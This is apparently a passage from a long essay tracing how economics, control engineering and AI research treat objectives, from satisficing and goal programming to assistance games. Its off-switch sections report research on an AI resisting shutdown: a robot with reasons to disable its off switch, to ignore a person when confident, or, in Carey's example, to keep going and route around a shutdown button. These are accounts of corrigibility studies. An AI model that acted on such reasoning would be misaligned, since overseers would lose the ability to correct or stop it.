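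The clearest evidence from a real market concerns used cars. Artinger and colleagues describe a study of online prices in which nearly all the dealers started high and cut the price at fixed intervals until the car sold. Two almost identical cars at one dealership could have different prices because one had been there longer. An equilibrium model of the market fitted the average price and the spread of prices well, but it didn't predict how each price changed over time. Dealers with more competitors waited less time between cuts, which suggests they had adapted the rule sensibly to local conditions.

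### Targets inside a firm

Simon had first noticed the problem in the mid-1930s, in Milwaukee's playgrounds. The school board and the public works department ran them jointly, and the two heads seemed to agree on what the programme was for. But they argued constantly about how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. Simon's economics textbooks implied that they should compare what an extra dollar would achieve in each use, but as he recalled in the lecture, nobody could measure that. One head saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city, and the other saw it as a place for children to play with adult guidance.

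Richard Cyert and James March, who had worked with Simon at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, made such disagreements part of economics in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They described a firm as a coalition of people who want different things and never combine them into one objective. The firm has separate targets for production, stock, sales, market share and profit, and its managers mostly deal with whichever target they are missing. Because they rarely consider all the targets at once, two targets can conflict for years without anyone having to choose between them.

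Like a person's aspiration level, a firm's targets move with experience:

new target = a × old target + b × own last result + c × similar firms' last result

where a, b and c add up to 1. If these are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a firm that aimed for sales of 100 and achieved 90 while its rivals achieved 110 will aim for 99 next time. When it misses a target, its managers look for a solution close to the problem, and search more widely only if that fails.

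Cyert and March tested part of the theory on a department store. For standard goods, the buyer divided the cost by 0.6 and rounded the result to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost $6 sold for $9.95. A computer model built from such rules predicted 188 of 197 prices to the cent. This is strong evidence about how the store set its prices, but it doesn't show that the store could have earned more by setting them differently. The standard mark-up may have survived because it was close to the most profitable one.

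### Goals that people discover by acting

Simon's 1955 paper mentions that a person doesn't know how much she likes cheese until she has eaten some, but leaves this out of the formal model. March took up the point in *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice* (1978), where he described a rational choice as two guesses, one about its uncertain consequences and one about the chooser's uncertain future preferences. Simon and his followers had worked mainly on the first, and March thought the second deserved the same attention.

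March's paper opens with a student who asked, after a lecture on decision theory, whether its procedures might make people's decisions worse. March took the question seriously because the theory assumes that people's preferences are stable, consistent, precise and exogenous, meaning that the choices they govern don't change them. Most people's preferences aren't like this. Someone might join a pottery class to fill her Tuesday evenings and find after a year that she cares most about teaching the beginners. She couldn't have set an aspiration level for teaching beforehand, and if she had picked a class by listing her existing aims, she might have taken French instead.

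March argued that vague goals are common and sometimes intelligent. They leave people room to develop better ones. In an organisation, they also make it harder for people to score well on a precise measure without doing what their managers wanted. But a person who works out her goals after acting can always decide that she wanted whatever she got, and then she has no way to recognise a mistake. March's argument is a good reason not to force people to state their objectives too early, but like Knight, he gives a designer little to build with.

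### Goal programming

Simon distinguished two ways to settle for less than the true optimum. An analyst can find the best solution to a simplified problem, as Simon had done by assuming quadratic costs in the paint factory, or a satisfactory solution to a more realistic one. Simon thought neither was better in general.

His Carnegie colleagues Abraham Charnes and William Cooper found a way to put targets into a linear program. Klein recounts that Cooper liked to solve a client's problem first and generalise the method afterwards, and that *goal programming* developed this way. It began in 1955 as a way to find a formula for executives' salaries, and Charnes and Cooper named it in 1961.

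Suppose the baker wants to earn at least £26 and make at least 7 loaves. No plan achieves both. Charnes and Cooper's method gives each target two extra variables, a shortfall s and an excess e, neither of which can be negative. With x cakes and y loaves,

3x + 2y + s₁ − e₁ = 26
y + s₂ − e₂ = 7

and the program minimises s₁ + w·s₂, where w is the weight on a missing loaf relative to a missing pound.

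If w is more than 1, the best plan is 3 cakes and 7 loaves, which earns £3 too little. If w is less than 1, it is 6 cakes and 4 loaves, which is 3 loaves short. The baker began with two targets and no exchange rate between bread and money, but she has to supply one when the targets conflict. In the other common version of the method, she ranks the targets instead. If bread comes first, the best plan includes the seventh loaf however much profit that loses, which is an even more extreme exchange rate.

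Goal programming is closer to satisficing when the targets are easy to meet. If the baker asks for only £24 and 5 loaves, two plans have no shortfall, and the program treats them as equally good. It also doesn't penalise her for earning more than £24, whereas a sum of squared misses like Theil's would.

### Design by inequalities

In 1973 Vladimir Zakian and U. Al-Naib, two control engineers in Manchester, proposed doing without the sum altogether. In their *method of inequalities*, the designer writes each requirement as a limit:

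φᵢ(p) ≤ Cᵢ for i = 1, …, m

Here p is the set of numbers the designer can adjust, such as the controller's gains. Each φᵢ measures a property of the result, such as overshoot, and Cᵢ is the largest acceptable value. Any p that meets all the limits is a solution. Engineers had used this kind of specification for servomechanisms before the war, but now a computer looks for a design that meets it.

When a design fails several requirements, the computer tries a small change to p and accepts it if every measure that is over its limit gets no worse and every measure within its limit stays there, so it never has to add up the failures. Suppose a device has to settle within 2 seconds and overshoot by at most 10%, and the first design takes 2.5 seconds and overshoots by 20%. The computer rejects a change that gives 1.9 seconds and 22%, because the overshoot has grown, but accepts one that gives 1.5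 seconds and 16%. From there, it can accept a design with 2 seconds and 5%, which meets both requirements, because the slower response is still within its limit.

Nobody ever decides how many seconds a percentage point of overshoot is worth. Zadeh had also wanted to keep the scores separate, but his approach left the engineer to choose from a set of good designs, whereas Zakian and Al-Naib's search stops at one. A failed search, however, doesn't show whether the limits are impossible to meet or the computer looked in the wrong places. The designer then has to decide which limit to relax.

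### Who sets the thresholds

Satisficing drops the maximum, and with separate thresholds it also drops the single scale, but it does much less to challenge the idea that the objective comes from outside. A house seller sets his own price, but a salesman gets his target from a manager, and an engineer may get the limit on overshoot from a client. A procedure that searches for a design within such limits takes them as given, just as the simplex method takes its objective function as given. Neither accounts for a requirement that nobody thought to write down.

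Thresholds can also come from an optimisation. Artinger and colleagues describe a test, developed for the Bank of England, for identifying banks at risk of failing. It classifies a bank as vulnerable if its leverage ratio is below 4.1%, however healthy its other figures are. The most accurate version used experts to choose the measures and their order, and statistics to set the thresholds. Fitting thresholds to past data requires a measure of how well they predict, so this step brings back an objective function. The test also gives more false alarms in order to miss fewer failing banks, and somebody had to decide that missing a failing bank was worse than a false alarm.

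Simon's moving aspiration level reduces the need to get the threshold right at the start, since experience corrects it. But someone also has to supply the rule for moving it, and the right rule depends on what the threshold is for. A seller who can't find a buyer at 90 can sensibly try 85, but an engineer who can't find a bridge design that meets the safety limit shouldn't relax the limit for that reason.

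## Designing for an objective that is not fully known

An engineer who doesn't know how firm a limit is can ask the client. From the 1960s, American researchers turned such questions into a procedure called *decision analysis*. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa wrote its standard textbook, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Later researchers doubted that the answers could ever be complete, and looked for ways to choose well while the objective is uncertain.

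### Building a client's utility function

Keeney and Raiffa's analyst starts by listing *attributes*, the measurable features of an outcome that matter to the client. In a study of where to put Mexico City's airport, these were cost, capacity, travel time, safety, noise and the number of people who would lose their homes. No official could rank every combination of all six, so the analyst looks for patterns in the client's preferences that let a few of the client's answers determine the rest.

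Suppose a tenant is choosing among flats with rents from £600 to £1,000 a month and journeys to work of 10 to 60 minutes. The analyst asks whether her attitude to gambles over rent depends on the journey, and whether her attitude to gambles over the journey depends on the rent. If neither does, her utility function must have the form

u = k₁·r + k₂·t + (1 − k₁ − k₂)·r·t

where r scores the rent and t the journey, each from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. To find k₁, he offers her a choice between a flat with the lowest rent and the longest journey, and a gamble with probability p of the best on both counts and otherwise the worst on both. If she is indifferent when p is 0.5, then k₁ is 0.5. Suppose a similar question about the journey gives a k₂ of 0.3, and r and t change evenly across their ranges.

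A flat at £600 with a 45-minute journey then scores 0.65, and one at £880 with a 35-minute journey scores 0.33. A tenant who insisted on a journey of at most 40 minutes would take the second. The analyst shows comparisons like this one to the client and revises the function if the client disagrees, much as Frisch did in his interviews with politicians.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had already found a reason to distrust the answers. In 1971 they reported experiments with pairs of bets such as these:

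- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

On average the bets are worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safer bet but set a higher minimum selling price for the riskier one. In one experiment, 127 of 173 students did this every time they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people who set a price start from the size of the prize and adjust too little for the odds. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain away these *preference reversals*, for example by paying people according to their answers, but the reversals persisted.

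An analyst who asks for choices and one who asks for prices could therefore build different functions for the same client. The experiments suggest that the question partly constructs the preference it is supposed to measure. But they don't show that people have no stable preferences, because they used bets of nearly equal value, for which a small influence can most easily reverse an answer. Few people would price a guaranteed £10 above a guaranteed £100. Unfortunately, a client is most likely to hire an analyst when the options are close in value.

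### Not knowing one's own utility

Richard Cyert, who had studied firms' targets with March, and the statistician Morris DeGroot developed Simon's remark about tasting cheese into a formal model in "Adaptive Utility" (1975). Their decision-maker has a probability distribution over her own utility function and revises it after experiencing the results of her choices.

Suppose a diner's usual cheese is worth 6 to her each night. She thinks a new one has a 30% chance of being worth 10 and a 70% chance of being worth 2, or 4.4 on average. If she has only one dinner left to plan, she should have the usual cheese. If she has ten, she should try the new one, because she can keep it if she likes it and go back if she doesn't:

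4.4 + 9 × (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6) = 69.2

Ten nights of the usual cheese would give her only 60. With these numbers, the experiment is worthwhile if she has at least three dinners left.

If the diner tries the new cheese on Monday and returns to the old one on Tuesday at the same prices, she will violate Samuelson's weak axiom, though her underlying utility function never changed. Like Stigler and Becker, Cyert and DeGroot could explain a change in behaviour without a change in tastes. In Cyert and DeGroot's account, the diner's information about her tastes changes.

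David Kreps, an economist at Stanford, asked in 1979 how someone would choose if she expected to learn her preferences later. In his setup, she first chooses a menu and later picks a dish from it. If she already knows she prefers chicken to fish, adding fish to a menu of chicken is worth nothing to her. But suppose there is a 60% chance that, when she picks, she will value chicken at 10 and fish at 4, and a 40% chance of the reverse. A menu with only chicken is then worth 7.6, one with only fish 6.4, and one with both 10, so she should be willing to give up as much as 2.4 to keep fish on the menu.

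Kreps considered a person whose ranking of menus is complete and transitive and meets two conditions. She never minds having more options, and if adding some dishes to a menu gains her nothing, adding them to a larger version of that menu also gains her nothing. Kreps proved that such a person ranks menus as if she had a list of possible future tastes and expected to choose the best dish under whichever taste she turned out to have. The first condition excludes someone who would rather not have cake in the house because it would tempt her. When a client does meet the conditions, a designer who doesn't know her objective has a reason to keep options open until the client can choose.

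### When a question is worth its cost

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a program that helps with decisions about prenatal tests and chooses its own questions about the patient's preferences. The two available tests could detect Down's syndrome but raised the risk of miscarriage, and the best choice depended heavily on how the patient felt about each outcome. Clinics often used one utility function for everybody, which had led to a recommendation to test all women over 35. A full interview would have needed to cover more than 70 possible outcomes, with several questions about each.

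The program starts with a probability distribution over utility functions, which it can estimate from the answers of earlier patients. It finds the best strategy for the average of these functions, then looks for the question whose answer is likely to improve that strategy most. After each answer it updates the distribution. It satisfices in learning the patient's objective, stopping when the expected loss from giving its advice now, instead of the best advice for the patient's true utilities, falls below a set level.

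A cook can work out the value of a question in the same way. Suppose a chilli is worth 10 to a guest who likes hot food and 2 to one who doesn't, and a mild stew is worth 6 to either. If there is a 70% chance that her guest likes hot food, the chilli is worth 7.6 on average. If she asks first, she can choose the dish that suits him and expect 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, so the question is worth 1.2. Asking whether he likes pepper on his eggs is worth nothing unless the answer could change what she cooks.

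Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, pointed out that a program can stop asking questions too soon if it evaluates each one separately. Suppose a cook can serve a mild stew, worth 6 to any guest, or a spicy fish dish, worth 10 to a guest who likes both chilli and fish and nothing to anyone else. Her guest has an even chance of liking each ingredient, independently, so the stew is the better choice. If she learns only that he likes chilli, or only that he likes fish, the fish dish is still worth just 5 on average, so neither question alone can change her decision. But if she asks about chilli, and then about fish when the first answer is yes, she can expect 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7. Even if each question reduces the value of the meal by 0.5, the plan is worthwhile, because she asks 1.5 questions on average, which takes away 0.75 of the 1 she gains.

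Boutilier therefore treated the whole interview as a Markov decision process in which the program can't observe the state. The state is the user's utility function, each question carries a penalty, and the interview ends when the program makes a decision. The user answers wrongly with a fixed probability, but her utility function never changes.

That assumption doesn't fit the people in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments. Their answers shifted in a consistent direction with the type of question, so a program that treated the shifts as random errors would narrow its estimate with each question without getting closer to the truth. Chajewska and colleagues noted that different ways of questioning the same patient gave very different utilities, and cited this as a reason to keep a distribution over utility functions instead of a single one. A distribution is better than false precision, but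 it helps less when all the answers share the same bias.

### Learning from what people do

A machine could also infer the objective from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gave methods for recovering a reward function from optimal behaviour, an updated form of Kalman's inverse problem. As in Kalman's problem, many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since no alternative does better. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This gives a definite answer, but a person's actual objective may not be the one that maximises this margin.

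People also make mistakes, so later methods usually assume that a person chooses an option of utility U with probability proportional to e^(βU), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. The inferred utility then depends on the assumed pattern of mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to separate a person's reward from her mistakes. Behaviour alone can't distinguish someone who maximises a reward from someone who minimises its opposite.

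Perfect behaviour can also leave the objective unclear. Suppose flour is the only sensible thing for a baker to fetch first if she is making bread, but flour, sugar and eggs are equally sensible if she is making a cake. A robot that thinks bread and cake equally likely sees her fetch flour. Its probability for bread should rise to

1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75

and no further, even if it knows that she never errs. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a limit of this kind appears whenever every best action for the true goal is also a best action for another goal. Its remedy is for the person to choose an action that teaches the robot her goal, and for the robot to interpret the action as teaching.

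### Objectives as a shared game

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) treated teaching as part of the problem to be solved. They noted that a robot that watches someone make coffee shouldn't learn to want coffee for itself. And a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because she never shows the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot boils dry.

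"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposed a game, now usually called an *assistance game*, between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a, b; θ), where s is the situation, a is the person's action, b is the robot's action and θ is a fixed number or list of numbers that describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot knows only a probability distribution over its possible values. Both gain if the robot estimates θ more accurately, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn.

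In their example, a person wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples.

| What she makes | Value of her two items | What the robot then makes | Value of the robot's items |
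|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 |

If she makes two staples, the robot infers that θ could be anything below 0.5 and makes only staples. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. She should therefore make one of each, even though two staples would be her best choice if the robot weren't learning from her. A robot that assumes people always demonstrate their best choice will misinterpret anyone who understands how it learns.

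Finding the best pair of strategies is difficult because the plan must specify what the person would do for each possible θ. With 5 actions and 10 possible objectives, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, plans for a single step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoids this exponential growth by using the fact that the person already knows everything relevant. Its method also works for people who don't act perfectly rationally.

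Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented the game as an answer to Wiener's warning about putting the wrong purpose into a machine. They thought the best solution was "not to put a specific purpose into the machine at all". But the robot in the game still has one fixed purpose, to maximise the person's reward, although the designer no longer has to write that reward down.

### A stated reward as evidence

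Most designers write down a reward. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot should treat that reward as evidence of what the designer wants. In their example, Alice trains a robot to reach a target by crossing dirt and grass, preferring dirt. She never thinks about lava, and her training maps have none.

The method assumes that Alice chose a reward that works well where she tested it. For each possible true reward, the probability that she would write the reward w is proportional to

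e^(β × true value of the behaviour that w produces in training)

A true reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it give the same value on maps without lava, so the reward Alice wrote is equally good evidence for both. The robot can therefore infer that she may care about lava even though her reward doesn't penalise it.

The robot also needs a cautious way to use this uncertainty. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, the direct route takes five steps, two of them on lava, and a detour around the lava takes nine. The robot assigns equal probability to a step on lava adding −10, 0 or +10. On average lava adds nothing, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the direct route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot plan for the worst case instead. The direct route could score as low as −25, so the robot takes the detour, which scores −9.

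In simulations, robots that used this method mostly avoided lava, even when Alice had given them no way to recognise it. They did worse when a program first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because none of those labels fitted lava. The researchers acknowledged that planning for the worst also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold, and hoped that robots would learn to ask. The method also fails if the robot considers no possible reward close to the true one.

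### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch if someone might use the switch before the machine finishes. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* whether uncertainty about the objective could remove that reason. In their model, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide.

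Suppose the act is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Then the three choices are worth

act at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4
switch off: 0
let an informed person decide: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Deferring is worth more because the person stops the act only when it would harm her. The difference of 4 is the value of her information, just as the cook's question was worth 1.2. If she makes the wrong choice one time in ten, deferring is still worth

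0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 20 = 6.8

and it beats acting at once as long as she errs less than one time in three.

The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes surer that the act is good:

| Probability that the act is good | Act at once | Defer to someone who never errs | Defer to someone who errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 6.8 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 |
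| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring to a person, and does worse if the person might err. Even at 95% certainty, it does slightly better by ignoring someone who errs one time in ten. Ignoring the person can be right, but only if the robot's confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

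Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't fix this, because a robot with no idea what people want can't choose anything useful to propose. In the researchers' simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. They also noted that their game makes the person the only source of information about her preferences. A robot that could learn them elsewhere might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

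*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes a robot that estimates a person's utilities from what she communicates. When she isn't fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those utilities, and even then it might not. This is a good argument against machine-learning methods that produce a single best estimate of what someone wants.

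The analysis also depends on where the uncertainty comes from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that the usual approach is to imagine that nature draws the value of the act from a distribution known to both players. For a real robot, a designer has to choose that distribution.

### When the robot considers the wrong possibilities

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what happens when the designer makes a mistake. In its example, a machine can take a safe route worth 1 to its user or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely. The machine knows these odds but not the value of θ, and the user can tell it what to do.

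In one case out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The machine then calculates that the risky route is worth either 2 or 54. It is still uncertain about θ and can learn it from the user's instructions, but the risky route has the higher calculated value either way, so the machine continues even if she tells it to shut down halfway. The error and a θ of 1 occur together in 5% of cases, with a loss of 50 each time. This lowers the average by 2.5, which is more than she could gain in the other cases.

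Carey considered several repairs. If the designer builds in a command that always shuts the machine down, the user can ask for the safe route and press the button if the machine does not follow the request, which gives her 0.9 on average. But a faulty machine whose model includes the button may find a route that avoids it. Giving the machine a large reward for shutting down makes a healthy machine shut down as well. Compensating it for exactly its expected loss works if avoiding the button slightly reduces its reward, but fails if avoiding the button slightly increases it.

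The off-switch theorem holds if the machine has the right set of possibilities and the right probabilities. Carey objects that people want an off switch mainly for cases where these assumptions fail. He wanted a small shutdown module that designers could check separately and that would work even if the rest of the program contained serious errors. This seems safer for emergencies. Uncertainty about the objective is more useful for everyday corrections, where the machine's model is roughly right and the person has information the machine lacks.

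### Helping people build houses

Until recently, researchers had tested assistance games mostly on toy problems with about ten possible objectives or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tested them on a problem with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft, in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, from a plan that the assistant can't see. Every correct block adds 1 to their shared reward and every wrong one subtracts 1.

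A standard reinforcement learning method failed. Early in training most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero learns to predict which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, then searches through possible sequences of actions using these predictions. In one test with a simulated person, it compared with other assistants as follows:

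| Assistant | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | none |
| Predicts and copies the person's next actions | 240 | 2% |
| Also trained to imitate an expert assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen people then built houses with different assistants without knowing which was which. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. AssistanceZero often corrected similar mistakes itself after someone removed a block it had put in the wrong place.

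The assistants' performance depended heavily on which simulated person they were trained with. Two models that assumed nearly rational behaviour finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Assistants trained with these two models performed worst. Training with models that combined planning with imitation of real players gave the best results. These findings support Carey's concern about wrong models in a milder setting.

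The experiment is strong evidence that a machine can work with an enormous number of possible objectives, but weaker evidence about people who don't know what they want, because each participant had a finished plan on the screen and only the assistant was uncertain about the objective. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to language models, with written task descriptions as the hidden goals and another model to judge whether the assistant has completed each task. This would give the assistant a reason to ask clarifying questions, but designers would still have to supply the tasks and the judge.

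### Whether there is a fixed objective to learn

In the standard assistance game, θ never changes. Suppose the tenant takes a flat with a long train journey, starts reading on the train and comes to value the time. A machine that assumes a fixed θ must treat either her earlier or her present answers as mistaken. Cyert and DeGroot could say that she has discovered what she always liked, but on March's account the experience may have given her a new goal. If the designer lets θ change, it may be easier for the machine to change what she wants than to provide it, and the designer must also decide which of her preferences the machine should serve.

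Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to using preferences as the basis for a machine's objective at all. They argue that people form preferences from reasons and values, and that some values have no common scale. A daughter deciding whether to move abroad for work may value both her career and caring for her father without having a rate at which she would trade one for the other. A machine that infers such a rate from her decision may apply it to choices where she would reject it. They think learning a reward function suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to make such trade-offs.

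One proposal is that machines should follow standards appropriate to their roles, which the people affected should negotiate. A general-purpose assistant, for example, would aim to be a good assistant rather than simply maximise its user's satisfaction. This handles a user who wants help to harm somebody better than maximising satisfaction does, and it doesn't require a complete ranking of outcomes. But the objective still comes from outside, as agreed standards, and people who disagree about values may disagree about those too.

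A defender of assistance games could reply that θ can represent anything, including standards, duties and plans for changing one's mind, and Laidlaw and colleagues define it broadly enough for that. But every possibility the designer adds to θ is another explanation for the same behaviour. A robot that considers only bread and cake learns a good deal from seeing the baker fetch flour, but it learns much less if it also considers that she may be keeping a promise, following a custom or trying out a new hobby.

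## Why the default spread and lasted

Assistance games are recent, but the given objective had critics from the start, and some of them, such as Knight, Zadeh and Hitch, held influential positions. Most courses in economics, control and operations research still begin with an objective supplied by someone else. Historians and participants offer five explanations for this: the easier mathematics of a fixed objective, computers that made a stated objective more useful, experts' wish to stay neutral about values, military funding, and teachers' need for problems with definite answers. All five could have been at work, but they predict different things about when and where the practice should appear.

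### Cases without computers or generals

| Case | Who wanted the answer | Digital computer |
|---|---|---|
| Robbins's definition of economics, 1932 | No client | No |
| Kantorovich's plywood problem, 1939 | A Soviet industrial trust | No |
| Massé's reservoirs, 1944 | French hydroelectric engineers | No |
| Dantzig's linear programming, 1947 | US Air Force | Expected, but not yet available |
| The Carnegie paint factory, 1950s | US Navy and a paint company | Not needed to apply the rule |
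| Kalman's regulator, 1960 | Aerospace engineers | Yes |

Economists took ends as given before they had computers or military contracts, and Kantorovich optimised a stated objective without either. The historian Judy Klein (2007), in *Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing*, adds the case of Pierre Massé, an engineer in the Pyrenees during the Second World War. France was short of coal, and Massé wanted its power stations to burn as little as possible, now and later. Each month someone had to decide how much water to release from the reservoirs without knowing how much rain would come. Massé's rule was to release more if an extra unit of water was worth more in the turbines now than its expected value later, and less if it was worth less.

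In 1951 Kenneth Arrow, Theodore Harris and Jacob Marschak took a similar approach to the US Navy's spare parts. They started from the military's existing rule of waiting until stock fell to a level s and then ordering enough to bring it up to S. They showed how to choose s and S from the pattern of demand, the cost of ordering and the penalty for running out. Klein attributes both studies to the needs of war. Despite their very different institutions, the French power system and the US Navy both had to ration something scarce without a market price to guide them. This seems to have mattered more than who the client was.

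Soviet and American control theorists also independently chose the same objective, which was to bring a moving object to rest in the shortest time. According to *session 9*, a blog for a university course (Weber, 2013), Donald Bushaw solved this problem in a Princeton doctoral thesis in 1952, and A. A. Feldbaum solved it in the Soviet Union at about the same time, a few years before Pontryagin's maximum principle. So the practice didn't depend on American universities or private contractors. But both countries were building missiles and fast aircraft, so we can't tell from this case how much the choice was due to the appeal of the mathematics and how much to military demand. Kantorovich's work on plywood is better evidence on that point because his client was civilian.

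### What military money bought

Philip Mirowski gives the military a much larger role in *Machine Dreams* (2002). As Klein summarises it, he traces a line of influence from John von Neumann to RAND, then to the Cowles Commission (a centre for mathematical economics, then in Chicago), and finally to the rest of economics. The Office of Naval Research spent over $29 million on mathematical research in 1949 alone, according to Klein's history of the Carnegie group. People also moved between these places. Arrow, for example, worked at both Cowles and RAND in the late 1940s.

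The timing partly fits Mirowski's account. Klein cites Roger Backhouse's finding that the share of theoretical articles in the *American Economic Review* that used algebra rose from 25% in 1940 to 80% in 1960. But Hicks and Samuelson had begun to make consumer theory mathematical in the 1930s, and according to Backhouse, formal optimisation, tested with statistics, became dominant after 1960. Mirowski's account therefore explains how this style of economics became normal better than it explains why economists took ends as given.

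Klein is more interested in how military clients changed the mathematics itself. In 1951 Richard Bellman was helping RAND plan repeated atomic strikes with bombers that might not come back. He published it as a problem about gold mining. A delicate machine can work either of two mines. On each trip it brings out a fixed fraction of the gold left in the mine, or it breaks down for good and brings out nothing. The owner wants as much gold as possible before the machine breaks.

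Suppose the first mine holds 60 tonnes, and the machine has a 90% chance of bringing out a fifth of it. The second holds 100 tonnes, and the machine has a 60% chance of bringing out half. One trip to the first mine yields 10.8 tonnes on average and one trip to the second yields 30. Yet with two trips, one to each mine, the owner should start with the first:

first mine, then second: 10.8 + 0.9 × 30 = 37.8
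second mine, then first: 30 + 0.6 × 10.8 ≈ 36.5

The best rule is to choose the mine with the higher ratio of expected haul to the chance of losing the machine. That ratio is 10.8/0.1 = 108 for the first mine and 30/0.4 = 75 for the second.

The rule works equally well whether the total is gold or destroyed targets, so Bellman could publish it without revealing secrets, and economists could reuse it for stocks and investment. Separating the objective from the solver made the method easy to use in other fields, but it also hid the decisions that went into the total. For example, Edward Quade, who directed the bombing study, recalled that a bomber shot down 30 miles short of its target received no credit for the damage its bomb would do there.

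Sponsors did not determine how researchers treated objectives. Herbert Simon, for example, treated them in several ways while working for military sponsors. He minimised quadratic costs for the Navy, but in work for the Air Force he and Charles Holt modelled a firm as a servomechanism that adjusts to whatever happens instead of predicting the future and optimising. Military money also paid for satisficing, the best-known alternative to maximising, which began in a RAND paper of 1953. Simon and two RAND researchers built the General Problem Solver, which used goal states.

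The work also continued after some sponsors stopped funding it, and it disappointed others. Charles Wilson, Eisenhower's Secretary of Defense, closed the Air Force's Project SCOOP in 1953 as part of a campaign against anything that resembled planning the American economy. Carnegie moved its unfinished studies to the Navy contract. Klein (2015), in *Implementation Rationality*, reports that RAND's economists were often frustrated by resistance to their optimal rules for managing inventories. The contracts seem to have led to new theory more readily than to changes in military practice.

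Much of the evidence about motives comes from founders' recollections decades later, and some of it is demonstrably unreliable. Bellman wrote in 1984 that he had invented the name "dynamic programming" in the autumn of 1950 to hide his mathematics from Wilson, who hated the word "research". But Wilson didn't take office until 1953, and Bellman had already used the name in a 1952 paper's title. He may have been thinking of another official, or he may have embellished the story. Dantzig's account of military ground rules and Quade's account of the bombing study are also recollections, though neither contains such an obvious error.

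### From the manager's objective to everyone's

The Carnegie researchers had tried to tell a factory manager what to do. One of them, John Muth, then introduced the idea of rational expectations. Robert Lucas, his colleague in the 1960s, later said that Chicago, where Lucas had studied, was so hostile to planning that nobody taught students to ask how resources should be allocated. He learned at Carnegie that this was a useful first question even for an economist who only wanted to explain behaviour.

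In 1971 Lucas and Edward Prescott used Bellman's method to describe how firms in a competitive industry plan their investment. They assumed that the industry as a whole behaves as if it maximised the benefit to consumers. The criterion that a manager had once supplied for his own factory was now part of a theory of how the economy works. As late as 1960, Dale Jorgenson had seen no evidence that explicit maximisation would help to explain how any actual economy accumulates capital.

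Klein points out the irony that government planning contracts helped produce a theory that government intervention is often useless or harmful. This makes it hard to attribute the theory to what the sponsors wanted. The contracts explain how Lucas came across the technique, but not why he and others found it convincing.

### Objectives that lead to theorems

The best-documented explanation is that people chose objectives they could solve for. In memoranda written at the time, Simon and his colleagues gave this reason for using quadratic costs, so the evidence doesn't depend on later recollection. The habit has lasted. *The Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Benjamin Recht, 2018) compares several ways to score a machine that should reach a given position. One penalises the square of its distance from the position, and another gives it a point only when it is exactly there. Recht advises that, since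 engineers design their own cost functions, "we should focus our attention on costs that are easier to solve."

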